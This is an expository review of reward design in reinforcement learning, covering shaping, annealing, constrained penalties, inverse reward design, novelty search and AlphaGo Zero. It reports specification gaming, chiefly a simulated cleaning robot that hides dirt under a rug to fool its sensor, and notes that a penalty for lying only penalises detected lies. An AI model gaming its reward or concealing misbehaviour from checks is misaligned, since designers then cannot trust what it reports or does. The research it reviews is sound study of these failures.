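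If a reward is given only once, the agent also needs a record of what it has already collected, like the Pokémon agent's map of visited coordinates. Without one, the same screen would sometimes bring a reward and sometimes not, and nothing the agent observes would explain the difference.

A one-time reward is usually given once per episode, so it needs a different rule when experience isn't divided into episodes. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested a one-time reward in this setting. The agent received 1 for interacting with a resource and lost 100 for dropping it, presumably to keep it from earning the reward again by picking the resource back up. Agents did better on the final test when the researchers changed the training environment than when they used this reward or one based on distance. The paper's explanation is that poorly chosen shaping changes which policy is best.

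### Fading the term out

Annealing reduces the term's weight to zero, so the learner finishes its training on the task's own reward. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, used it to train simulated four-legged and humanoid bodies for one-against-one games such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. Winning earned 1,000 and losing cost 1,000, but a body that can't yet stand or walk almost never wins by accident. The researchers therefore began with a readable "exploration reward" for things like standing up, moving forward and getting closer to the goal. The reward at each step was

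α × exploration reward + (1 − α) × competition reward

where the competition reward came only at the end of a game. The weight α fell in a straight line to zero, and a typical run used the exploration reward for only 10% to 15% of training. The agents went on to learn blocking, ducking, tackling and ways of fooling an opponent, and many of these skills had no exploration term of their own.

*Emergent collective intelligence from massive-agent cooperation and competition* (2023) compares training with and without such a change, in a game where each side controls many agents and tries to own more cities. With only a win/loss reward, the win rate stayed near zero. Dense rewards were therefore necessary at first, but keeping them throughout limited the win rate to about 50%. Switching from the dense rewards to a sparser one based on cities raised it quickly to 70% and eventually to 85%, and a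 further switch to a win/loss reward took it above 90%.

The timing of annealing matters because it removes the shaping term but leaves the policy the learner has already learned. In the corridor, if the designer withdraws the first-arrival bonus too early, the walker returns to the near exit. Annealing also can't correct a walker that a misplaced bonus has already led to that exit, because the original reward keeps it there.

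How quickly the reward changes may also matter. After a sudden switch, the learner's value estimates still fit the old reward. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026), which adds reward terms partway through training instead of removing them, warns that a sudden switch can destabilise the policy, while a very slow one wastes computing time. It predicts that sudden switches will be safer when the new reward includes the old one.

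Whether a behaviour survives the removal of its shaping term probably depends on whether the task also rewards it. Bansal and colleagues' agents could still run after training mostly without a reward for running, probably because agents that move poorly lose. If DeepSeek had faded out its reward for reasoning in one language, R1 might well have drifted back to mixing two, because only that term rewarded the behaviour. This evidence is indirect, since neither study of games measured a particular behaviour before and after its term was removed. A designer can test the idea directly by saving a trained agent, continuing its training without the term, and counting how often the behaviour still occurs.

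### Advice that never enters the reward

With ordinary annealing, the shaping term enters the learner's value estimates, which the learner later has to correct. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) keep the term out of those estimates from the start. They wanted a method that could use any advice, because people may find it much easier to say "moving right or down is good" than to give every state a score that works as a potential.

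Harutyunyan and colleagues had offered a solution in 2015, called dynamic potential-based advice. While the agent trains, the program learns a potential Φ(s, a) for each action in each state and pays the agent γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). It learns the potential by treating the advice, with its sign reversed, as a reward. On average, Φ therefore settles where

Φ(s, a) = −advice + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging this gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice. Once the potential has converged, the agent receives the raw advice as a reward, which potential-based shaping was supposed to avoid.

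Behboudian and colleagues found the error in the proof. A potential that depends on the action shifts the values of different actions in the same state by different amounts, so the agent must add Φ back before comparing them. The 2015 paper used the initial Φ for this correction, so the correction was zero if Φ started at zero. It should have used the current Φ, which changes throughout training.

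They confirmed this on a grid of four cells, with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. The 2015 method never settled on the best route, even with extra exploration. The corrected version did, but with it, good advice made learning slower than no advice. When advice is always positive, Φ keeps falling, so the agent adds back a more negative number than the one used in its earlier rewards. This discourages the moves that the advice recommends.

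Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), is simpler:

1. Learn the usual table of action values, Q(s, a), from the task reward alone.
2. Learn a second table, A(s, a), from the advice alone. It estimates how much advice reward will follow each action in the long run.
3. Choose the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ξA(s, a), apart from occasional random exploration.
4. Start with ξ = 1 and reduce it by 1/C after every episode.
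5. Once ξ reaches zero, choose by Q alone.

The advice affects where the agent goes, and therefore what it experiences, but doesn't change the reward it learns from. On the four-cell grid, PIES found the best route despite the bad advice. With good advice, it learned faster than an agent without advice, both on a 20 × 20 grid and at balancing a pole on a cart.

The test with bad advice was rather easy, because Behboudian and colleagues chose C to suit the quality of the advice. On the small grid they set C to 50 for good advice and 5 for bad, so the bad advice was gone after five episodes. Someone who doesn't know whether their advice is good can't choose C to suit it. A poor choice should slow learning without changing the goal, but only if the learner explores enough to correct itself. The experiments used tables and a simple linear method. A policy gradient learner might still settle in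 a local optimum while the advice is influencing it, and stay there after the advice is gone.

### When the term has to stay

A designer can't fade out a term whose purpose is to forbid something. Such a term is usually a penalty, λ × c, where c measures how much the learner does the forbidden thing. If the forbidden act earns more reward than the penalty removes, the learner does best by doing it anyway. A constraint instead requires the learner to maximise its reward while keeping the total of c at or below a limit K. Many methods enforce this limit by raising λ while the learner exceeds it and lowering λ otherwise.

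In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) studied a case small enough to account for every unit of reward. A cleaning robot has 40 steps on a 5 × 5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. It can vacuum up one patch at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, so covering dirt and vacuuming it up both raise the count. The true objective counts only dirt delivered to the bin.

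Before training anything, Osei wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. The policy that hid dirt had an average sensor reading of 24.0 and made no deliveries, while the one that delivered dirt had an average reading of 23.9 and averaged 3.6 deliveries. Any designer who can imagine a way to cheat could run the same test to expose the fault.

The trained agents received reward for improving the sensor reading. Only a few cells in this grid matter, and random exploration rarely led to useful sequences of actions. Osei also added potential-based shaping that used the distance to the nearest dirt or, when the robot was carrying some, the distance to the bin and then to the next patch. This shaping could neither make a new way of cheating optimal nor remove the existing one. With it, the robot reached the dirt sooner and then covered it.

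The second agent also lost 2 whenever it covered dirt and 2 if it was still carrying dirt at the end. The table shows one final run of each agent.

| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading at the end | 23 | 23 |
| Patches covered | 2 | 0 |
| Patches delivered | 0 | 2 |
| Total cost, before multiplying by λ | 2 | 1 |

The sensor can't distinguish between the two agents. The penalty removed the covering, but the paper's claim that it also removed abandonment doesn't fit the reported numbers. With no covering, a cost of 1 can only mean that the robot ended the episode still holding dirt. Discounting may be part of the reason. At the study's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 that is 14 steps away counts for slightly less than the immediate reward of 1 for picking up the dirt.

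Osei proves that, in this grid, the improvement in the sensor reading equals deliveries plus cost. A hard limit of K on the cost would therefore guarantee at least as many deliveries as the improvement minus K. (The reported improvements are 2 and 3, which is hard to reconcile with both agents ending at 23 on the same layout.) A robot that does nothing also satisfies this guarantee, which makes it weaker than it sounds. The guarantee also depends on a cost that covers every way to cheat, and Osei could list them all only because the environment is small.

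The experiment's "constraint" was a penalty with λ fixed at 2, not a hard limit, and it was tested on a single layout. The penalised agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's deliveries fell back towards those of the unpenalised agent, so the demonstrations may have mattered as much as the penalty.

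Lee, Hong and Agrawal do adjust the weight during training. Their method, HEPO, trains two policies side by side. One learns from the shaping terms alone. The other learns from

(1 + α) × task reward + shaping terms

If the second policy does worse at the task than the first, α rises and the task reward counts for more. If it does better, α falls. The aim is a policy that performs the task at least as well as one trained only on the shaping terms.

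They argue that this is a more practical aim than leaving the best policy unchanged, because methods with that guarantee often perform worse than training on the shaping terms alone. On 29 simulated robot tasks with expert-written rewards, they report that HEPO improved on standard training. In a separate study, it reached expert-level performance with rewards written by non-experts. But HEPO needs the task reward during training, which Osei's robot never received. Its floor also depends on the shaping terms, so the constraint has little effect when those terms don't lead to useful learning.

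### Situations the designer did not foresee

Penalties and constraints cover only the faults someone has thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests that a robot should treat a written reward as evidence about what its designer wants, and take into account where the designer tested it. The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. It then infers which true goals would have made the written reward a sensible choice.

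In their example, a robot has to reach a target over dirt and grass. The designer never thinks of lava, so the written reward leaves it out. With invented numbers, reaching the target adds 10 to the reward and each step subtracts 1. On a new map, the direct route takes four steps and crosses lava, and the route around it takes eight. Suppose the robot considers three possibilities for what the designer would say about lava.

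| True value of crossing lava | Direct route | Way round |
|---|---|---|
| 0, as written | 6 | 2 |
| −20 | −14 | 2 |
| +20 | 26 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2 |
| Worst case | −14 | 2 |

Training included no lava, so all three possibilities would have led to the same behaviour there. The written reward gives no reason to prefer one of them. A robot that takes the reward literally or averages over the possibilities crosses the lava, while one that compares worst cases goes round it.

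In simulated grids, robots using this method entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally, even when they had no lava sensor and had to work from raw readings. The method also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training gave different readings on new terrain. The robot then headed for a target on which both agreed.

The table also shows the main drawback, which is that the robot would avoid the new ground even if it were worth 20, because it avoids anything unfamiliar that might be bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important. The method also has to solve planning problems as part of its reasoning, so it is hard to scale up. Their version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, requires only that a program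 can update probabilities over the candidate rewards.

A more basic limit is that the method assumes the written reward works reasonably well in training and the designer's errors are random. Booth and colleagues found many rewards that already failed in the training task, and the errors had a common cause. Reward P25, which made the agent drink forever, would be misleading evidence about its author's goal.

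### Starting from outcomes

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, published in August, try to prevent such errors with a fixed procedure. For a route planner, it would go roughly like this:

1. List what the passenger wants and keep asking why. "Avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time", and "avoid tolls" becomes "minimise cost".
2. Choose something measurable for each aim, such as trip duration in seconds and cost in dollars.
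3. Draw a graph of which quantities affect which others, and let an algorithm find the cheapest set that accounts for the ones that matter.
4. Set the weights by asking the passenger to choose between invented trips.

The last step works by elimination. Suppose a minute is worth somewhere between nothing and a dollar to the passenger. Their answer to whether they would pay $5 to save ten minutes rules out half of that range, and five such questions narrow it to a range about three cents wide. With more terms the geometry is harder, but the number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than the number of terms.

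The framework has a proof for step 3 and known bounds for step 4, but Shi and Knox report no experiments, trained agents or user study. Several assumptions would need testing, including that the weights combine in a simple sum, that someone knows the causal graph, and that every answer is correct, since a mistaken answer permanently rules out the correct weights. Step 3 lets the designer replace an outcome with its causes, which reduces the measurement needed but may bring back the problem Marklund and colleagues describe, in which means replace ends.

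### Comparing a reward with people's rankings

Another test needs no training run at all. A person ranks some recorded behaviours, the reward function ranks the same ones by total reward, and the designer compares the two rankings. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It is a form of Kendall's tau, and without ties it equals

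(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

Suppose a driving reward gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten averages 4, so the reward ranks that driver above a parked car, although most people would not. The reward's ranking matches most people's on the other five of the six possible pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the score if all the behaviours start from the same situation, so a designer can add such a term without repeating the test.

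Eleven practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty, the task that Booth and colleagues studied. They picked the reward that trained better agents 93% of the time with the score and 65% without it. But the "expert" ranking came from the task metric, so the study didn't test how well the score works with a real person's less consistent judgements.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave eleven practitioners the harder problem of tuning eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft, guided by an expert's choices between video clips. Six saw the score after every change. Agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for agents trained on the rewards of the five who didn't see it. But the groups were tiny, and the reported spread in the group without the score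 implies that one person's reward nearly always worked and the other four almost never did. Seeing the score also saved little work, since participants changed the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it. The researchers therefore went on to fit rewards to people's choices automatically.

The same score can check a learned reward that nobody can read. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) compared five methods of learning a reward for a simulated running task and found scores from 0.02 to 0.88 against the task's own reward.

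A reward can score highly and still have a serious fault, because the score counts every pair equally while training favours whichever behaviour earns the most reward. Suppose a reward ranks 12 behaviours perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first. Only 11 of the 66 pairs are wrong, so the score is again 0.67, yet training on this reward would push an agent towards the worst behaviour. If nobody has recorded that behaviour, the score could be a perfect 1.

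## How much human knowledge does a reward need?

Most of these checks would be unnecessary if designers kept their knowledge out of the reward. Sutton and Barto (2018) recommend this in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, writing that a reward should specify what the learner is to achieve, not how. Their example is a chess program, which should be rewarded only for winning. If it were also rewarded for taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board, it might find a way to take pieces even if that meant losing the game.

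Sutton and Barto don't want designers to throw their knowledge away. They recommend putting it in the learner's initial policy or its initial estimates of value. If v₀(s) is the designer's guess at how good each state is, the learner can use the estimate

v̂(s) = v₀(s) + wᵀx(s)

where x(s) describes the state in numbers and learning adjusts the weights w, which begin at zero. For values stored in a table, starting from a guess has the same effect as potential-based shaping, as Wiewiora proved. So the rule is compatible with potentials but excludes direct bonuses.

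Outside games like chess, the line between "what" and "how" is less clear. The same chapter mentions rewarding a walking robot at every step for moving forward, which counts as "how" only if the robot has a destination. Booth and colleagues also point out that the textbook's Dyna-Q+ algorithm breaks the textbook's own rule by giving the learner a bonus for actions it hasn't tried for a long time.

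Sutton and Barto also describe a case in which the "what" alone failed. Reddy and colleagues (2016) trained a simulated glider to gain height in rising, turbulent air. They first rewarded it at the end of each flight for the altitude it had gained, with a large penalty for touching the ground. The glider did not learn from this reward in flights of realistic length. The most successful reward depended on the vertical speed and acceleration of the air at each step. With it, the glider learned in a few hundred flights of two and a half minutes each and almost stopped hitting the ground. The researchers still judged the glider by the height it gained.

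### Does built-in knowledge lose in the end?

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues more broadly against building in human knowledge. He says that researchers often build what they know into their programs, which satisfies them and always helps at first. Later, progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that uses far more computation for search and learning. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He grants that human knowledge and computation need not conflict, but says that in practice they do, partly because time spent on one is taken from the other.

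A bonus for captures is built-in knowledge, so by the essay's argument it should help now and become an obstacle later, although the essay doesn't discuss rewards.

Go is the best test among Sutton's examples, because DeepMind built versions of the same program with and without human knowledge. According to DeepMind (2017), earlier versions of AlphaGo first learned from thousands of games between people. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned only by playing itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that after three days AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0.

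That score understates the value of human knowledge, because the two programs also differed in design. Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of network improved playing strength by over 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 means winning about three games in four. Merging two networks into one added around 600 more. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it used Zero's algorithm and network design together with human data and hand-made input features.

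| Program | Human knowledge of Go | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games and features | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games and features, with Zero's algorithm | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | The rules only | 5,185 |

About three-quarters of the improvement from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero was already present in AlphaGo Master, which still relied on human knowledge. Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11, so leaving out that knowledge seems to have helped, but by much less than Zero's famous score against Lee suggests.

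Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same design as the self-taught player's to predict the moves of human experts. It played better than the self-taught player at first. The self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours, although the self-taught player remained worse at predicting human moves.

Zero also learned things in a different order from people. Capturing "ladders" are among the first things a human beginner learns, but Zero learned them only much later in training. A designer who ordered subgoal bonuses like a Go course would probably have got the order wrong. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver says that Zero rediscovered the corner sequences people play and then replaced some of them with its own. A permanent reward for playing the human sequences could have prevented that.

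None of this is direct evidence about shaping, because the earlier versions also learned from winning and losing. Their human knowledge was in the example games and the input features. Go also suits a win/loss reward unusually well. A program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so one side wins every game, even when both play at random. The reward is sparse, but the program always has wins to learn from, unlike a robot stuck on a plateau because it fails every time.

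### When a learner does better with a different goal

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, question whether the learner's reward should match the designer's goal at all. They treat the reward as one more setting to choose. Write F(h) for the designer's score for everything the agent does in its lifetime, h. The optimal reward is then

r* = the reward r that gives the highest average F(h) when the agent learns from r

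The average covers all the environments the agent might face. This definition doesn't require r* to resemble F. A reward that differs from F might help an agent that learns slowly or can't plan far ahead, but it wouldn't help one with unlimited time and computing power.

They tested the idea on the original version of Hungry Thirsty, with a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The designer's score counted only the steps on which the agent wasn't hungry. A program tried 3,240 rewards, and many of them scored higher than any reward that ignored thirst. All of these higher-scoring rewards gave a hungry agent less when it was thirsty than when it wasn't. The best difference was just 0.04, and only a narrow range around it helped. Some rewards made quenching thirst so attractive that the agent didn't eat often enough, and many of Booth and colleagues' participants wrote rewards by hand that had the same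 fault.

The agent did very badly when its reward was the designer's own goal, with a positive reward for not being hungry and zero otherwise. Singh and colleagues suspect that the agent needed negative rewards to explore. Its value estimates started near zero, so a small penalty for each hungry step would make untried actions look better than familiar ones. Starting with higher value estimates might have had a similar effect without changing the reward.

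In a second experiment, the agent had to open a box and eat the food inside on the next step, or the food escaped. In one condition, the boxes contained no food for the first half of the agent's life. The best of about 54,000 rewards made opening boxes worthwhile in itself. The agent practised opening them for 10,000 steps, although this earned nothing under the designer's score, and was ready to eat as soon as food appeared.

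Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) studied specific agent limitations in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. Their agent is a bird that looks for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. When it eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. In one experiment, the bird could see the worm only when standing on it and couldn't remember where it had already looked. The table shows their results, converted to worms eaten per 10,000 steps.

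| Agent | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 60 |
| Learns from the designer's reward (1 for each worm) | 0.09 |
| Learns from the best reward found | 745 |
| Remembers where it has looked | 1,153 |

With the designer's own reward, the bird ate far less than one that moved at random, probably because it kept basing its plans on places where it had found food before, although the next worm always appeared somewhere else.

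The best reward added a bonus for doing something the bird hadn't recently done in its current position. The weight on this bonus was nearly seven times the weight on eating, so someone reading the reward would hardly guess that the designer wanted the bird to eat worms. The bonus also had to be permanent. The bird never gained the memory that the bonus replaced, so annealing the bonus to zero would have brought back the original failure.

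In another experiment the bird could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. The bonus helped most at intermediate depths, where it sometimes helped as much as planning at least two more steps ahead. It made no difference to a bird that couldn't plan at all, or to one that could plan the eight steps needed to reach any worm. Sorg and colleagues expect that, in general, a separate reward helps less as the agent becomes less limited.

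If Sorg and colleagues are right, the optimal-reward argument is compatible with *The Bitter Lesson*. Both imply that a helpful reward term loses its value as computation grows, but Sutton writes about what happens over decades, while Sorg and colleagues write about the learner a designer has today. But the bird that couldn't see the worm lacked information about where it had been, and extra computation would not have helped because it could already plan without limit.

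Sutton and Barto accept this argument near the end of their textbook. They write that an agent's goal should not always be the same as its designer's, which seems to conflict with the rule they give for chess. The two are easier to reconcile if an automated search, rather than the designer, chooses the extra term. Singh, Sorg and their colleagues used searches that scored each reward on the designer's goal, and Sutton and Barto cite this work as evidence that intuition isn't always enough. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues call the earlier results "weak mitigation" because they show only that a better reward exists, which a designer still has to find.

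### What people bring to a game

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people rely on prior knowledge when they can learn almost nothing from the reward. Their game has platforms, ladders, spikes, an enemy, a key and a door. They told players to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, but not what the goal was or what would earn a reward. The game ended when the player reached the door with the key. The researchers then changed how the game looked while keeping its structure and shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version.

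| Change to the game | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As in the fourth row, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
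| Coloured decoy blocks hide the objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All visual cues about objects hidden | 20 | 40 |

The 20-minute figure probably understates how hard the last version was. So many people gave up that the researchers more than doubled the payment for finishing.

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were drawn as plain blocks, only 42 of 120 players did. Players of the original game had supplied their own subgoal, which a designer would give a program as a shaping bonus for reaching the key.

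The more general assumptions mattered more. Knowing what a key is for saved players about two and a half minutes. Hiding which blocks were objects added another three and a half, because players could no longer assume that anything that stood out was worth visiting. This suggests that a reward for visiting distinct objects might be more useful than one about keys, and it would also work in games without keys. Dubey and colleagues didn't test such a reward on a program, and people had designed the game for other people to understand.

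In a simpler game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with normal graphics and 6,500 when the meaningful pictures were replaced. A curiosity-based learning program needed about 4 million for either version. Even without the familiar pictures, people were about 600 times as efficient, so most of their advantage came from something other than recognizing the pictures.

### Other places for the knowledge

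A designer can give a program some of this knowledge through examples of human behaviour instead of a reward. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, used both. It first learned to imitate recorded human games. During reinforcement learning, it then received extra rewards for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order in which the player built buildings. The strategies came from different human games, so these rewards didn't push AlphaStar towards a single style.

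DeepMind also trained versions with less human knowledge. The version without human data was much weaker than the full system, the opposite of the result in Go. Adding rewards for following human strategies worked better than imitation alone. Much of the map in StarCraft is hidden, and a strategy may succeed only after thousands of small actions, so a program that starts from random play is unlikely to discover most good strategies. DeepMind broke the "what, not how" rule with AlphaStar's reward and it worked, but the "how" came from records of real games, so nobody had to invent a formula for good play.

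Sutton and Barto also discuss inferring a reward from an expert's behaviour, but the behaviour never determines the reward completely. For instance, a reward that is the same everywhere makes any behaviour optimal.

Pretraining supplies human knowledge less selectively than reward shaping does. R1-Zero needed almost no shaping because pretraining on text had already given it much of the knowledge it required, and nobody had to decide which parts to reward.

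Designers can also put knowledge into the environment. The Dota 2 researchers sometimes made Roshan weak enough to beat, and the model that couldn't solve a family of puzzles started by learning from easier ones. Sutton and Barto recommend this kind of staged training, including changing the reward itself in stages, as Skinner did with animals. They point out that sparse reward is partly a problem with the policy, because a better policy would reach the same rewards more often. Starting with easier tasks improves the policy without changing the reward.

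The least specific reward is a general bonus for exploring. The bird's bonus for actions it had not taken recently contains no information about worms or corridors. In two further experiments, Sorg and colleagues gave the bird a bonus for less-tried actions and a penalty for being in places where its predictions kept failing. They tuned the weights separately for a world with a dark room and a world with a strong fan. The weights tuned for each world also worked well in the other, and a single rounded set worked well in both. A bonus for reaching the far corridor would not have transferred between them.

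### When the objective is the trap

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley took the argument for exploration further with a method called novelty search. In a maze with dead ends near the exit, a program that earns reward for getting closer to the exit will settle in a dead end. Lehman and Stanley concluded that an ambitious objective can be a poor guide to its own achievement, because the necessary first steps may look nothing like the goal. Novelty search therefore ignores the objective. It scores each attempt by how different its outcome is from earlier ones:

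novelty = average distance to the k most similar outcomes so far

In a maze, the outcome can be the place where an attempt ended. A dead end soon stops earning reward because the program has been there before. In experiments, programs rewarded for ending in new places found the way out of mazes with dead ends far more reliably than programs rewarded for being close to the exit.

The method still needs some human knowledge, because someone has to decide what counts as a difference. In the corridor with two exits, suppose the outcome is the exit the walker uses. A walker that steps right and turns back leaves by the usual exit, so its attempt counts as nothing new. Novelty then gives no direction until the walker happens to reach the far exit, which it almost never does once it has settled near p = 0. If the outcome is instead the farthest cell the walker reached, each step farther right counts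 as new, and the search moves steadily towards the far exit. This measure contains much the same knowledge as the first-arrival bonus.

Novelty search also stops rewarding arrival at the far exit once that is no longer new, so someone has to check the attempts against the real goal and keep the best. In a large world with many possible outcomes, most of the search may go into ones that nobody wants. A poor measure of difference can also keep a learner in front of animated flowers because they keep looking different.

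### How mistakes show themselves

Every one of these places can hold wrong knowledge. The mistakes differ in how visible they are and in whether further training removes them.

| Where the knowledge goes | Effect of a mistake | How it shows | What can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reward term | May make the wrong behaviour best | Training reward rises but the task metric doesn't | Someone has to change the term |
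| Starting values or a potential | Slower learning | Little early progress | Experience, if the learner explores enough |
| Demonstrations | The learner copies human habits and limits | Often only beside a better player | Further training on the task reward |
| Pretraining | Unwanted habits of unclear origin | Sometimes only in unfamiliar situations | More training, without a clear place to start |
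| Easier or altered tasks | Skills that don't transfer | A poor score on the real task | A different set of tasks |
| Exploration bonus | Time wasted on distractions | The learner lingers somewhere pointless | Fading the bonus out or redefining novelty |

The direct reward term is the only entry where more training can make the result worse. A learner that starts from bad values or a clumsy demonstration is still trained on the right objective. The players with misleading pictures took longer than those with plain blocks, 6.1 minutes against 4.3, but finishing the game still required the key and the door, so they eventually worked out what the pictures stood for. A program rewarded for touching the ice cream, which stood in for the spikes, could have learned to keep touching it.

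Further training doesn't always correct the other mistakes, because a learner that starts in a bad local optimum can stay there, whatever put it there. The limits of demonstrations can also be hard to see. The network that learned from Go experts predicted their moves as well as the best earlier programs, and only games against the self-taught player showed how much stronger it could have been.

A fault in a readable reward is still easier to trace than one from pretraining, where nobody can point to the text responsible.

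### Innate drives as a model

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that researchers have neglected rewards altogether. He expects them to return to agents that learn mainly by reinforcement, and he worries about what very capable ones would want. A reward takes up very little code but largely determines what the agent ends up doing. For example, a program that learns to win at Othello will learn to lose just as skilfully if the signs of its rewards are reversed. Yet he says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically spends only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be.

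One of his examples shows that a readable description of a reward can differ from the reward a program gives. "A penalty for lying" sounds sensible, but in practice it is a penalty for getting caught lying, because the program can only penalise the lies it detects.

Byrnes looks to the brain for a better model. He says people have a built-in reward function made up of innate drives, such as avoiding pain and eating when hungry, and that some of these drives lead people, at least sometimes, to be compassionate and follow social norms. If neuroscientists could work out how, designers might be able to build something similar. Byrnes has hypotheses about the mechanism but says they need much more experimental support. He also says a suitable reward for machines may not exist.

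He argues for brain-like agents partly by pointing out that a person learns to drive in about a week, while self-driving cars have taken dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. Commenters on the essay objected that the person already has years of experience of the world and of watching others drive, and that engineers have spent a century adapting roads, signs and cars to human abilities. One concluded that these factors explain much of the gap and that the reward function is probably not the main cause. Dubey and colleagues' results fit that objection, since their players had the same innate drives in every version of the game but took eleven times as long without the visual cues.

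The objection weakens the comparison but doesn't address Byrnes's main concern. He wants a reward that makes an agent care about people, and knowing how to drive or what a key is for wouldn't make it care. Another commenter asked why anyone believes that the brain uses reinforcement learning. Byrnes replied that this is controversial and depends largely on how broadly one defines the term.

Innate drives can go wrong in the same way as shaping terms. Sutton and Barto note that animals can't observe their own evolutionary fitness or judge the nutritional value of most foods, so people evolved to find certain tastes rewarding. This reward works as a substitute under the conditions in which it evolved, but it may do harm in different environments.
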